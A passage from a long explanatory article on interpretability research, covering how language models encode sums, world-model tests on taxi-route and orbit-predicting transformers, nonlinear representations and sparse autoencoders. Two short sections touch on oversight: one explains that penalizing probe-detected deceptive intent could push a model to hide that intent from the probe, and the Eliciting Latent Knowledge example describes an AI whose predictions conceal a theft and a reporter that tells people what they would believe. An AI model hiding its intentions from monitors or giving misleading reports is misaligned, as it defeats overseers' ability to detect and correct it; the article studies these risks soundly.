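and the matching one for sines, which work for every pair of numbers.

To check that GPT-J uses this code, the researchers gave the model a sum with the wrong first number and replaced the activations at that number with the values the helix formula gives for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the score of the correct answer by 7.21. The real activations raised it by 8.34, and their nine largest principal components, which use as many numbers as the helix, raised it by 6.13. A helix fitted to numbers in scrambled order did not have this effect. The code is less complete for other tasks. When GPT-J had to multiply by 1.5, the helix raised the score by 5.16 and the principal components raised it by 6.65.

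At the final position, after the equals sign, the activations match the helix for the sum. In GPT-J, attention heads bring the codes for the two numbers to this position, mostly in layers 9 to 14. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build the code for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. This is strong evidence that the sum has a helical code, but it doesn't by itself establish that the MLPs calculate the sum by rotating dials, because many separate rules could together produce the same code.

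### An estimate and a last digit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers studied a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced its MLP neurons with features that are easier to interpret, traced how the features affect one another, and tested the results by intervening on the original model. When the model adds 36 and 59, it uses two pathways in parallel. One estimates the sum at about 92, and the other handles only the last digits. The last-digit pathway includes a feature that the paper describes as an entry in a lookup table, which is active for numbers ending in 6 and 9 and favors answers ending in 5. Together, the pathways give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

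The last-digit pathway consists of memorized facts, but it can still be completely general. There are only 55 unordered pairs of last digits, and a table containing all of them would give the right last digit for any sum. The estimate only needs to be off by less than five. If the correct sum is 95, an estimate of 89 would lead to the answer 85, because 85 is closer to 89 than 95 is.

Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small part of what the model does. The two pathways may therefore be only part of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds.

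### Do the accounts conflict?

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* and *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* both cover GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and their findings may be compatible even though their titles sound like opposites. The first mainly describes what individual neurons respond to, and the second mainly describes how the activations encode numbers. A neuron that responds to numbers leaving a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 could be reading the part of the encoding that repeats every 5 numbers. A neuron that responds to sums between 240 and 270 could be reading the part that changes linearly with the number. Claude's two pathways divide the problem in a similar way, into rough size and last digit.

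The descriptions don't fit together perfectly. One of the subtraction neurons in Llama3-8B responds to results that are multiples of 8, but none of the four dials has 8 steps. The descriptions also conflict on whether one procedure produces all the sums or each sum depends on whichever rules apply.

Unusual inputs can help to show whether a model adds by a general method or a collection of rules. A general method should work about as well for 142 + 157 as for 42 + 57, whereas the rules may work only for the numbers they cover. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J got 80.5% of sums right when both numbers were below 100, but Nikankin and colleagues found that it got only 23% right with numbers up to 300. The prompts were different, so not all of the drop is due to the size of the numbers. But GPT-J's representation of numbers also changes abruptly at 100, which suggests that what it learned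 about smaller numbers doesn't fully carry over to larger ones. By contrast, Llama3-8B was still right 97% of the time with numbers up to 300.

A model can fail on unusual inputs even if it doesn't rely on heuristics. The networks that combined shuffles in pairs had learned a method that is valid for any sequence, yet their accuracy dropped steeply on sequences longer than roughly the training length. The type of mistake is more informative. At some lengths, the networks that started with the odd-or-even shortcut gave a wrong arrangement with the correct parity (odd or even), as we would expect if they work out parity and arrangement separately. Similarly, if a model's sums were often wrong by exactly ten, this would suggest that it gets the last digit right but misjudges the size.

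Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. More rules applied to the problems it got wrong, although they had expected that fewer might. The neurons' combined push toward the correct answer was weaker on those problems, though only slightly, so the model seems to fail because its rules are imprecise rather than missing. All the answers fit into a single token. Longer numbers would be a harder test because Llama3-8B processes them as several tokens. A procedure like the one children learn would still work there, but a neuron that favors the tokens for 250 to 259 could help only if the model also had a way to combine the tokens.

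## Accurate predictors of taxi routes and orbits

Unusual inputs can reveal a model's shortcuts without anyone looking inside it. Another test that uses only the model's outputs checks whether they fit a single picture of the world. The model should allow the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same situation, and different sets of continuations after two that lead to different situations.

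In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into two tests and applied them to transformers trained on routes through Manhattan. The transformers almost always chose legal turns but did badly on at least one of the tests, and the researchers concluded that the transformers were "very far from recovering the true street map". In September 2026, Beckmann and colleagues looked inside one of these transformers and found an accurate map.

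### Why legal moves are not enough

The tests apply to worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as board games and street networks. In such a world, a model that accepts exactly the legal next moves after every possible history has learned the rules completely, but one that is right 99% of the time may have learned nothing about the state.

Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full, ignoring any lines of four. The state is the number of discs in each column, and a move is legal if its column has room. If the grid has 1,000 rows, a model that picks columns at random, without reading the game so far, makes a legal move in more than 99% of states.

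Longer continuations reveal this model's flaws. Suppose two boards differ only in column 1, which has room for three more discs on one board and four on the other. Playing column 1 four times in a row is legal only on the second board, and no shorter continuation distinguishes the two. The Myhill–Nerode theorem guarantees that, for any two different states in the most compact description of such a world, some continuation is legal from only one of them.

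### Compression and distinction

Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as accepted if the model gives every step a probability above 1%. Their compression test takes two routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination. They sample 30 continuations from the model after the first route and check whether the model also accepts them after the second. The pair fails if the model rejects any of them.

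The distinction test takes two histories that lead to different states. Let $D$ be the set of continuations that are legal after the first history but not after the second, and let $B$ contain those that stop at the first move that separates the two. $D_m$ and $B_m$ are the same sets according to the model, with "accepted" in place of "legal". Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B \cap D_m|}{|B|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|B_m \cap D|}{|B_m|}$$

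Recall is the share of real differences that the model captures, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real. The model that picks columns at random accepts every continuation after every history, so it passes every compression test but has zero recall.

### An incoherent map of Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues trained one network on shortest routes, one on shortest routes through simulated traffic, and one on random routes. Each training sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns in compass directions, such as N or SW. The table shows each network's scores, where 1 is perfect.

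| Training routes | Top choice is legal | Probe finds current intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The first column is rounded, since every network made some mistakes. Between 96% and 99% of their complete routes were valid, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time.

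The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by the networks' routes. They kept the intersections in their true places and followed 6,400 generated routes turn by turn, drawing the real street when a turn was legal and otherwise adding whichever new street allowed the largest number of the following turns. Even for the network trained on random routes, the resulting map included streets that ran in a different direction from their labels and streets that would need flyovers to cross others.

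A control used correct routes with turns changed at random, at the same error rate as the network. The map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors were not just isolated mistakes. But the control imitates a driver who sometimes writes down the wrong turn. A driver who has a good map but is mistaken about his location would make different errors, because he would choose turns that are legal where he thinks he is.

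Detours also made the network trained on shortest routes less reliable. When the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones, its share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%, and replacing 10% reduced it to 8%. The network trained on random routes still produced valid routes 97% of the time with half its turns randomly replaced. Its success rate fell to 51% only when the researchers replaced three quarters of its turns, each time with the legal turn it had ranked lowest.

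The version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression, which reflects the weakness described earlier, while the version trained on random games scored 0.98. On routes, the scores depend heavily on the 1% threshold. With a threshold of 0.01% instead, the network trained on random routes scored 0.79 on compression and still had a distinction recall of 0.97. With a threshold of 0.0001%, its compression score rose to 0.99 but its recall fell to 0.11. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) proposes avoiding such thresholds by testing models on adversarial sequences, which are chosen to make them fail.

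Similar tests on older language models also found inconsistencies. GPT-4 solved every puzzle about seating three people when the clues fully determined the answer. But it passed the compression test, which compared different clues with the same implications, for only 21% of states. Wolfram and Schein, in *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*, found that GPT-4o repeated its mistakes when they reworded or translated a question, but was often inconsistent across very different questions that relied on the same information.

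### Moving the taxi inside the network

Beckmann and colleagues studied the network trained on random routes. To find how it represents an intersection, they averaged the activations over many visits there and subtracted the average for all intersections. They could identify almost every intersection from the activations with at least 90% accuracy.

To test whether the network uses these codes, they tried to "teleport" the taxi. Suppose the destination is one move north of intersection X and one move east of intersection T. A taxi at X should go north. The researchers subtracted the code for X, $u_X$, from the activations at layer 11 and added the code for T, $u_T$:

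$$h' = h + 1.5\,u_T - 1.5\,u_X$$

If the network uses the codes as positions, it should now go east. In a sample of 200 such scenes, it made the right move for T 93% of the time, compared with 8% when the researchers used the codes of random intersections and never without an edit. The edit worked in at least one scene for 99.3% of the 4,202 intersections they could test, and in more than half the scenes for 94%. Edits using directions from a linear probe worked at most 59% of the time, although the probe read the taxi's position almost as accurately as the averaged codes did.

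A street map also needs the streets between intersections, so Beckmann and colleagues looked for those too. In one test, they added an intersection's code to an otherwise averaged input, gave the network a move, and checked which intersection's code grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of 8,934 streets and in the top five for 93.3%. In another test, they trained a linear probe for each of the eight compass directions to predict where a move would lead. At intersections left out of training, the probes were right 89.2% of the time, compared with 0.03% with shuffled labels.

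The test that adds a code is better evidence of a transition model, because the network itself has to get from one intersection to the next. A probe might compute part of that step itself. The codes also contain latitude and longitude ($R^2$ of 0.988), so a probe for "north" could partly rely on finding the nearest code a little farther north.

However, the first test doesn't work reliably on other networks. Probes scored 81.9% on a smaller network trained on the same kind of routes. But when the researchers added a code, the correct next intersection was among the network's top five predictions only 39.7% of the time. Beckmann and colleagues suspect the artificial input is the problem, since it supplies only one past position and the network normally uses several. They treat success on this test as sufficient but not necessary evidence that a network encodes streets.

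They also argue that the network meets Shea's requirement that a system exploit the correspondence between its inner states and the world. The teleportation edits show that the network uses the codes of individual intersections but, as the researchers acknowledge, not that it uses the map-like layout of those codes.

### Keeping track of position and finding the destination

The network keeps a running estimate of where the taxi is. When Beckmann and colleagues erased the positions stored at earlier steps of routes about 30 moves long, the accuracy of reading the current intersection fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. When they erased all but the last six positions, accuracy was 91.7%. Erasing the same amount of other information had no effect.

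To get anywhere, the network also needs to know which legal turn to take. Beckmann and colleagues found a representation of the direction from the taxi to its destination, which they call a goal compass. They sorted activations into 16 groups by this direction, after removing differences between intersections. If $\mu_b$ is the average for group $b$ and $\theta_b$ its angle, the compass lies in the plane of

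$$v_{\cos} = \sum_b \cos(\theta_b)\,\mu_b, \qquad v_{\sin} = \sum_b \sin(\theta_b)\,\mu_b$$

The angle of the activations in this plane gives the direction to the destination with a typical error of 18 degrees. When the researchers changed the angle to represent a direction they chose, the taxi's path over the next 12 moves followed that direction to within about 18 degrees.

Removing the compass left more than 99% of moves legal, but the share of routes that reached a destination 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94% to 23%. Removing a random plane made no difference. Staying on the streets and heading for a destination therefore depend on different parts of the network.

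### How a good map can produce bad routes

The network stores 4,516 intersection codes in superposition, mostly within 244 dimensions, so the codes overlap. The angle between a code and its nearest neighbor averages 48 degrees.

A simplified calculation shows how this causes errors. Let $w$ be the strength of the true intersection's code in the activations, and $\theta$ the angle between it and some wrong code. Because of the overlap, the wrong code reads $w\cos\theta$ even without noise. It becomes the stronger of the two if noise raises it, relative to the true one, by more than

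$$w(1-\cos\theta)$$

| Strength of true code | Noise needed, similar code ($\cos\theta = 0.65$) | Noise needed, nearly unrelated code ($\cos\theta = 0.1$) |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 140 | 360 |
| 200 | 70 | 180 |

A weaker signal therefore makes every confusion easier, and the network confuses intersections with similar codes first.

The routes that Vafa and colleagues used to draw their map create these conditions. Their starting points were typically 32 moves from the destination, compared with nine in training. States in which the taxi was still at least 20 moves from its destination after 60 moves made up 0.1% of training states and 5.4% of states on the test routes. The true code is unusually weak in these states, which accounted for 57% of the routes that went off the map.

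Even under these conditions, the researchers could read the taxi's true position 99% of the time, and only 8.5% of routes included an illegal move. They sorted most of the illegal moves into four kinds. The last column shows how much of the probability of illegal moves disappeared when the researchers removed everything but the true intersection from the position codes.

| Failure | Share of illegal moves | What happens | Illegal probability removed |
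|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal slip | 25% | A wrong code with some similarity to the true one is strongest | 80% |
| Silent slip | 24% | The true code is strongest, but wrong ones still promote illegal moves | 90% |
| Full corruption | 29% | The true code is very weak and an unrelated one is strongest | 63% |
| Giving up | 16% | A signal to stop is active and the position codes are noisy | 74% |

The compression test measured much the same problem. For all 146 pairs of routes, including the 94 that failed, Beckmann and colleagues could read the correct shared intersection from the network after each route. The network had represented the two routes as leading to the same place, and its errors came later, during the long continuations. When they kept the routes fixed and moved only the destination farther away, the score fell from 0.983 to 0.167.

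The test can also overrate a network. Early in training, a smaller network had a compression score of 0.404, although only 1.8% of its routes stayed on the streets. It could pass by accepting the same illegal moves after both histories.

Lost position may not explain all of the network's failures. When the researchers added the true intersection's code after every move, the share of routes without illegal moves rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, which removed about two thirds of the failures. Success with detours rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the compression score only from 0.524 to 0.691. Most failures on those two tests remained, so either the added code was not enough to restore the position or the network has other weaknesses too.

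### Why intersections with the same legal moves have similar codes

The network tends to give similar codes to intersections with the same legal moves, such as two where a taxi can go only north or east, even if they are miles apart. When the researchers averaged the codes in each group of intersections with the same legal moves, 91% of codes were closest to their own group's average. Beckmann and colleagues call this grouping "affordance packing", after the psychological term for the actions that a situation allows. Nearby intersections also have somewhat similar codes, but the effect is weaker.

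One reason is that representing the legal moves helps a network predict the next turn even before it represents the exact intersection. The smaller network learned in this order. After 3,000 training steps, it got the complete set of legal moves right for 98% of intersections, but the researchers could reliably identify only 22% of intersections from its activations. By the end of training, they could identify 99.6%, and the grouping had loosened slightly but was still there.

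The grouping also makes errors less harmful. If the network confuses two intersections with the same exits, its next turn will still be legal. When the network recovered from an error, the wrong intersection typically had exactly the same legal moves as the true one. The stored past positions could then correct the estimate before the mistake mattered.

The order of learning explains how the grouping arises, at least in the one training run studied. Training may preserve the grouping because it protects against errors, but this is less certain, since nobody has compared the network with one whose codes lack the grouping.

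### Networks trained on shortest routes

Beckmann and colleagues applied the same methods to the other two networks, with very different results.

| Training routes | Intersections reliably read | Teleportation works in most scenes | Probe finds next intersection | Compass error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 12.7% | 14.9% | 23.5% | 25.8° |
| Shortest, with traffic | 17.1% | 16.9% | 12.2% | 23.2° |
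| Random | 99.6% | 94.0% | 89.2% | 18.1° |

These two networks have a working sense of direction but apparently only a poor map of the streets. A network trained only on efficient routes may not need a better one, because a sense of direction and rough knowledge of the streets are often enough for those routes. Random routes include turns that no efficient driver would take.

Part of the gap comes from the method. In a separate test on the network trained on shortest routes, a linear probe found the current intersection 92.3% of the time, compared with 53.9% for averaged codes. But teleportation worked 20.5% of the time with the probe's directions, compared with 35.5% with averaged codes. The network's activations therefore contain the taxi's position, but neither method found a form of it that the network uses reliably.

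### A network that predicts orbits

The German astronomer Johannes Kepler found in the 17th century that planets move in ellipses, which made it possible to predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Here $F$ is the force between two bodies with masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at a distance $r$, and $G$ is a constant. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts orbits has learned anything like this law. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. On new systems, the model's predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999. Their squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet stays where it is.

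They then trained it further to predict forces. For our own solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the predictions for the other points were poor. In a larger test with simulated systems, they used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to see what law the predicted forces followed. It returned a different formula for each of five samples, all of them nonsensical. One was

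$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$$

A simple method that received the true masses and positions produced Newton's law every time.

That comparison is not entirely fair. A planet's acceleration $a$ is the force divided by its mass:

$$a = \frac{F}{m_2} = \frac{G\,m_1}{r^2}$$

When the sun is much heavier than the planet, the planet's mass cancels out of the calculation of its acceleration, so two planets of different masses can follow the same orbit. Nobody could work out a planet's mass from its path alone, but the gravitational force depends on that mass. The simple method received the masses directly.

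Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by giving the transformer two true force values from each test system. They also got a nonsensical formula from a network trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion reveals more about those masses. For our solar system, they removed the dependence on mass by scaling the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1. The predictions were still poor. This is good evidence that the network did not generalize as Newton's law would. The formulas themselves mean little, because symbolic regression returns some formula even for predictions that follow no simple law.

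The researchers also ran a more general test, the inductive bias probe, which resembles the compression and distinction tests. They trained copies of a network on many small datasets whose labels depended only on the true state. They checked whether the copies gave the same answer for inputs in the same state and different answers for inputs in different states, and the orbit network did badly.

An Othello result shows why a low score is hard to interpret. A transformer trained on Othello was no better than an untrained one at giving the same answer for the same board (0.703 and 0.708). But after both were trained to predict which player had more discs, the Othello-trained model was right 95.6% of the time and the other 75.4%. The Othello-trained model had clearly learned something useful about the board. It may have scored low because the small datasets led it to rely on other information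 in its activations, such as the order of the moves.

Vafa and colleagues also gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions of a planet and ten force values, without labeling them as forces. Most of their predictions for the remaining values were poor. The models' training data certainly covered Newton's law, so the test measured whether they would recognize that it applied.

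### Kepler-like and Newton-like solutions

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the design choices that lead a transformer toward one solution or the other. They started with the way Vafa and colleagues had represented positions, which was to sort each coordinate into one of 7,000 bins and treat each bin as a separate token. Each token's initial vector was chosen at random, so at the start of training the vectors for neighboring bins were no more alike than those for distant ones.

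The network learned their order only partly. A linear probe on its token vectors recovered the coordinates with an $R^2$ of 0.86, and points on a circular orbit became four blurred clouds. In small experiments with waves in one dimension, the error depended on the number of training tokens $D$ and bins $V$ roughly as

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\,D^{-1.15}\,V^{1.33}$$

By this formula, a network with ten times as many bins needs about 14 times as much data to learn their order equally well.

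The network predicted positions almost perfectly, so its later layers must have had accurate information about them in some form. Liu and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that a network with such a poor map can't compute distances reliably, and so can't compute gravity. They do acknowledge that the map might be nonlinear.

Their own networks used continuous coordinates instead of bins. At first, small errors accumulated until the predicted planet crashed into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the earlier positions during training made the networks much more robust, and they then predicted orbits better than networks with bins.

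The last choice was how many past positions the network could see. Two are enough in their simulations, because the sun's pull is always the same at a given distance. If $r_t$ is the planet's position at step $t$ and $\Delta t$ the time between steps, then approximately

$$r_{t+1} = 2r_t - r_{t-1} + a_t\,\Delta t^2$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the effect of gravity. For example, suppose a planet circles the sun at distance 1 and speed 1, and $\Delta t = 0.2$. One step ago it was at (0.980, −0.199), and now it is at (1, 0). In a straight line it would move to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity pulls it 0.04 toward the sun, to (0.980, 0.199), which is the next point on the circle.

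The table gives the approximate $R^2$ of the best linear probes for the force and for the shape of the ellipse.

| Past positions visible | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network seems to calculate forces, as Newton would, when its context is short, and to fit an ellipse to the whole path, as Kepler would, when its context is long. The Kepler-like network predicted more accurately, probably because fitting a curve to many points averages out errors.

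Both networks receive enough information to compute the force and the ellipse, so the probes show which of the two is easy to read from each network's activations. Liu and colleagues did not edit the activations to test which one each network uses. Their Newton-like network also hasn't learned the whole law, because the sun's pull never varied in training. The suns in Vafa and colleagues' data had different masses, so a network would need at least three positions to compute how strongly a particular sun pulls.

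### What behavior revealed and what it hid

The 2024 conclusion about the taxi networks was wrong for the network trained on random routes but still looks right for those trained on shortest routes. A turn depends on the map, the taxi's estimated position and how the network combines them, so a fault in any of these can cause the same illegal turn.

The behavioral finding holds for all three. A network that almost always chooses legal turns can fail when a route takes it into unfamiliar conditions. An engineer, unlike a passenger, has reason to care whether the network lacks a map or has one but loses track of its position, because in the second case it may mainly need training on long routes where the destination is still far away.

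Accurate prediction of orbits doesn't show that a network has learned Newton's law, since an ellipse gives the same predictions for a single planet and its sun. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa notes that Kepler's and Newton's models worked about equally well on one task, but that Newton's could also generalize to other tasks.

But poor force predictions after further training don't show that the original network had no variable for force or acceleration. Liu and colleagues examined only that network's token vectors, so its later layers might contain one. An edit like the taxi teleportation could test this, and their Newton-like network would be the easiest place to start. In the example above, increasing the represented force by half should move the predicted position from (0.980, 0.199) to (0.960, 0.199).

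## Representations that current tools can miss or misname

A network trained on orbits may contain a variable for force in layers that nobody has examined. Even if the network has an explicit variable for force, not just a tacit one, and uses it, a researcher could miss it by looking for the wrong format or having no name for it. The researcher could also find the variable but be wrong about what it stands for.

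### Days in a circle

As mentioned earlier, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, much like the goal compass in the taxi network. If $d$ is the day, counting from Monday as 0, the circle encodes it as

$$\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi d}{7},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi d}{7}\right)$$

These two numbers identify the day exactly. But a linear regression probe predicting $d$ itself from a perfect circle would get an $R^2$ of only 0.66, and a researcher who used only that probe would conclude that the model represents the day only roughly.

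In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) tested whether models use such circles to complete sentences like "Two days from Monday is". In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they replaced the circle's coordinates at the word "Monday" with those of another day and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. GPT-2 also has the circle, but it answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions correctly, one more than expected from guessing.

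Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B adds months as numbers rather than by turning around its circle of months. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same neurons as for ordinary sums, and then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activations from a month question into an unrelated sum, the model usually answered with the total from the month question, 14 (or sometimes 114). This total was often right even when the model had answered the month question incorrectly.

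The two results are compatible, since the model can use the circle to identify August and a different code to do the addition. A probe for the circle of months, however, can't reliably find the answer at the final token in layer 18, where the addition happens. The answer is already there as a number, but the circle appears only in layers 22 to 25.

A researcher can also find the circle and read too much into it. Engels and colleagues noticed that "very early on Monday" shifts the activation slightly toward Sunday, which suggested that points between two days represent times of day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B in *Spokes, not a Ring*. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days are at least 44 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far as clock times did. Pushing the activation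 halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted departure time for a train by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. Days of the week are themselves separate, so the result may not hold for something continuous, such as color. But it shows that a smooth curve drawn through a few real activations can pass through points that don't represent anything in the model.

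### Strength instead of direction

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a representation that, unlike a circular one, doesn't occupy its own part of the activation space. They trained recurrent networks to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols. These networks read one symbol at a time and update a single vector. The smallest networks, with vectors of 48 or 64 numbers, repeated at least 95% of sequences perfectly.

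In these networks, a symbol has the same direction wherever it occurs, and its strength indicates its position. Suppose there are only two symbols, A and B, and two positions, with a strength of 1 for the first and 0.1 for the second:

| Sequence | Total strength of A | Is the second symbol A? |
|---|---|---|
| BB | 0 | No |
| BA | 0.1 | Yes |
| AB | 1 | No |
| AA | 1.1 | Yes |

The strength of B is always 1.1 minus the strength of A, so it adds no information. A linear probe's score can therefore only rise or only fall as the strength of A increases, so it can't switch from "no" to "yes" to "no" and back to "yes". The network can still read this code by outputting the strongest symbol first, subtracting it, and then reading the next one.

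Linear probes and probes with a hidden layer failed to recover the whole sequence from the 64-number networks. Swapping a separate linear subspace for each position almost never worked in the smallest networks, though it worked at least 91% of the time in networks with 512 or more numbers. Csordás and colleagues kept looking because the small networks could clearly do the task. They noticed that the gates controlling how much of each new symbol enters the vector closed gradually, and guessed that the networks encoded a symbol's position by how strongly they stored it. Edits based on this guess worked 83% to 87% of the time, and a probe built for this encoding was about 98% accurate.

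In this case, reliable behavior was a good reason to keep searching after the standard tools failed. But the format may be rare. It suits a list that the network reads back in a fixed order, only the smallest networks depended on it, and nobody has shown that large transformers use it.

Transformers may also spread a variable over several attention heads or layers, which tools designed for one layer handle badly, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) notes. In the extreme case, no part alone carries any information about the variable, just as you can't tell whether a staircase light with two switches is on by looking at only one switch. Suppose the variable is a digit, one head outputs a random digit, and another outputs the last digit of their sum. Each output looks random by itself, but subtracting the first from the second, modulo 10,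 gives the variable.

### A scrambled board

A hypothetical version of Othello-GPT works out the board, scrambles it with a cipher whose key is in its parameters, carries the scrambled board through ten layers, and unscrambles it just before choosing a move.

Scrambling is reversible, so no information is lost. If $Z$ is the board and $S$ its scrambled form, then

$$I(Z;S) = H(Z)$$

The scrambled board also meets the criteria for use and error. The network's moves depend on it, and if the network scrambled the wrong board, it would choose moves that are legal on that board.

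But a probe trained on those ten layers would probably do no better than guessing. To memorize which scrambled form goes with which board, it would need training examples of every board, and 64 squares with three possible contents each allow about $3.4 \times 10^{30}$ arrangements. Otherwise it would have to work out the cipher from examples, and cryptographers design ciphers to prevent that. So those layers contain the board, but no feasible amount of probing would find it there.

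The researcher has other options, because the key and the unscrambling step are both in the network. A probe placed after that step would find the board easily. The researcher could also copy the entire scrambled state from one game into another. The network would then play as if it were in the first game, which would show that the state affects its moves, even if the researcher can't decode it. The search is harder if the network unscrambles only the few squares it needs for each move. Then no layer contains the whole board in readable form, and the researcher would have to understand the unscrambling itself.

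Ordinary training puts little pressure on a network to scramble its representation of the board, because scrambling uses up layers and parameters, and every layer that uses the board would have to unscramble it. This changes if developers penalize a model whenever a probe detects something, such as an intention to deceive. Training can then reduce the penalty either by removing the intention or by encoding it in a form that the probe can't read.

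### Variables that nobody has named

A supervised probe needs labels. Researchers could find the board state in a network trained on Othello moves because they knew the rules and could label every square. Even then, they first labeled the pieces "black" and "white", when the network was using "mine" and "yours". If a network that predicts how proteins fold relies on a property that no biologist has thought of, nobody can label examples of it.

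Sparse autoencoders, like the one that broke up the truth probe's direction in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, need no labels. If $z$ is the list of feature strengths for activations $h$, and $D(z)$ is the version of $h$ rebuilt from that list, training minimizes

$$\lVert h - D(z)\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

The first term penalizes errors in rebuilding the activations. The second penalizes the total strength of the features, so that only a few are active at once. Researchers then try to name each feature from the texts that activate it most. Engels and colleagues used such features to find the circle of weekdays. They grouped features with similar directions, and one group contained the days in order.

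Sparse autoencoders are built on the assumption that features are directions and that few are active at a time, so they can miss variables in other formats. The features they find also depend on the text used for training. Sharkey and colleagues cite a case in which autoencoders trained on general text had no good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chats did. Autoencoders also lose information. When researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million features, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

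*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) raises doubts about the features that these autoencoders find. It tested them on artificial data built from known features. Three of the four leading types of autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, even though they explained about 71% of the variation in the data. On real activations, the paper compared trained autoencoders with versions whose feature directions or activation patterns were fixed at random. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the trained ones, and 0.73 for editing the model's behavior, compared with 0.72.

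These comparisons show that the usual scores can't establish that a dictionary's features are real, but a trained autoencoder may still contain real features that the scores fail to identify. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers retrain the same autoencoder from a different random start, often fewer than half of the features stay the same. Features can also have unexpected gaps. For example, a feature for words starting with S may not activate on "short" because a feature for that particular word activates instead.

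*Position* (2025), which defends autoencoders, accepts that they may be worse than other tools at acting on known concepts but argues that their strength is in discovering unknown ones. This seems right if researchers treat each feature as a hypothesis. Once a feature has suggested a concept, they can label new examples, train an ordinary probe and test it with interventions. This is harder when people have no word for the concept, because someone still has to recognize what the texts that activate the feature have in common.

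### Flies and dark specks

Finding a state and showing that the network uses it doesn't establish what the state stands for. A frog has nerve cells that fire when a fly passes, and it snaps at the fly. These cells also fire for any other small dark moving speck, including a pellet on a thread. They might stand for flies, in which case the frog is mistaken about the pellet, or for small dark specks, in which case it isn't. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because the cells could also stand for "a fly or a pellet". The earlier example of an object that looks like a face raises the same problem.

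Interventions don't settle the question. If an experimenter stimulates the cells, the frog will snap whichever description is correct.

One answer, as with the face, is to appeal to function. Snapping at specks helped the frog's ancestors only because the specks were usually insects, so the cells' function is to detect food, and they respond to the pellet by mistake. But to predict what the frog will do next, we need to know that it snaps at specks. Although the history of a state can tell us what it is supposed to track, safety researchers usually need to know what a neural network's states respond to, because its future behavior depends on that.

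### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, 2021) describes a case in which this difference could be disastrous. An AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what a camera will show after each action it could take. Some actions might let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI's internal model might include the theft, but the predicted image would still show a diamond.

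The researchers want to train a "reporter" that reads the AI's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They can train it only on cases where people know the answer. Two different reporters would do equally well on those cases. One translates what the AI's internal model contains about the diamond. The other predicts what a person looking at the camera image would believe and gives that as its answer. Their answers differ only when the image misleads people, which is when the answer matters. If people were fooled in even a few training cases and labeled them wrongly, the second reporter would score higher.

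### What truth probes read

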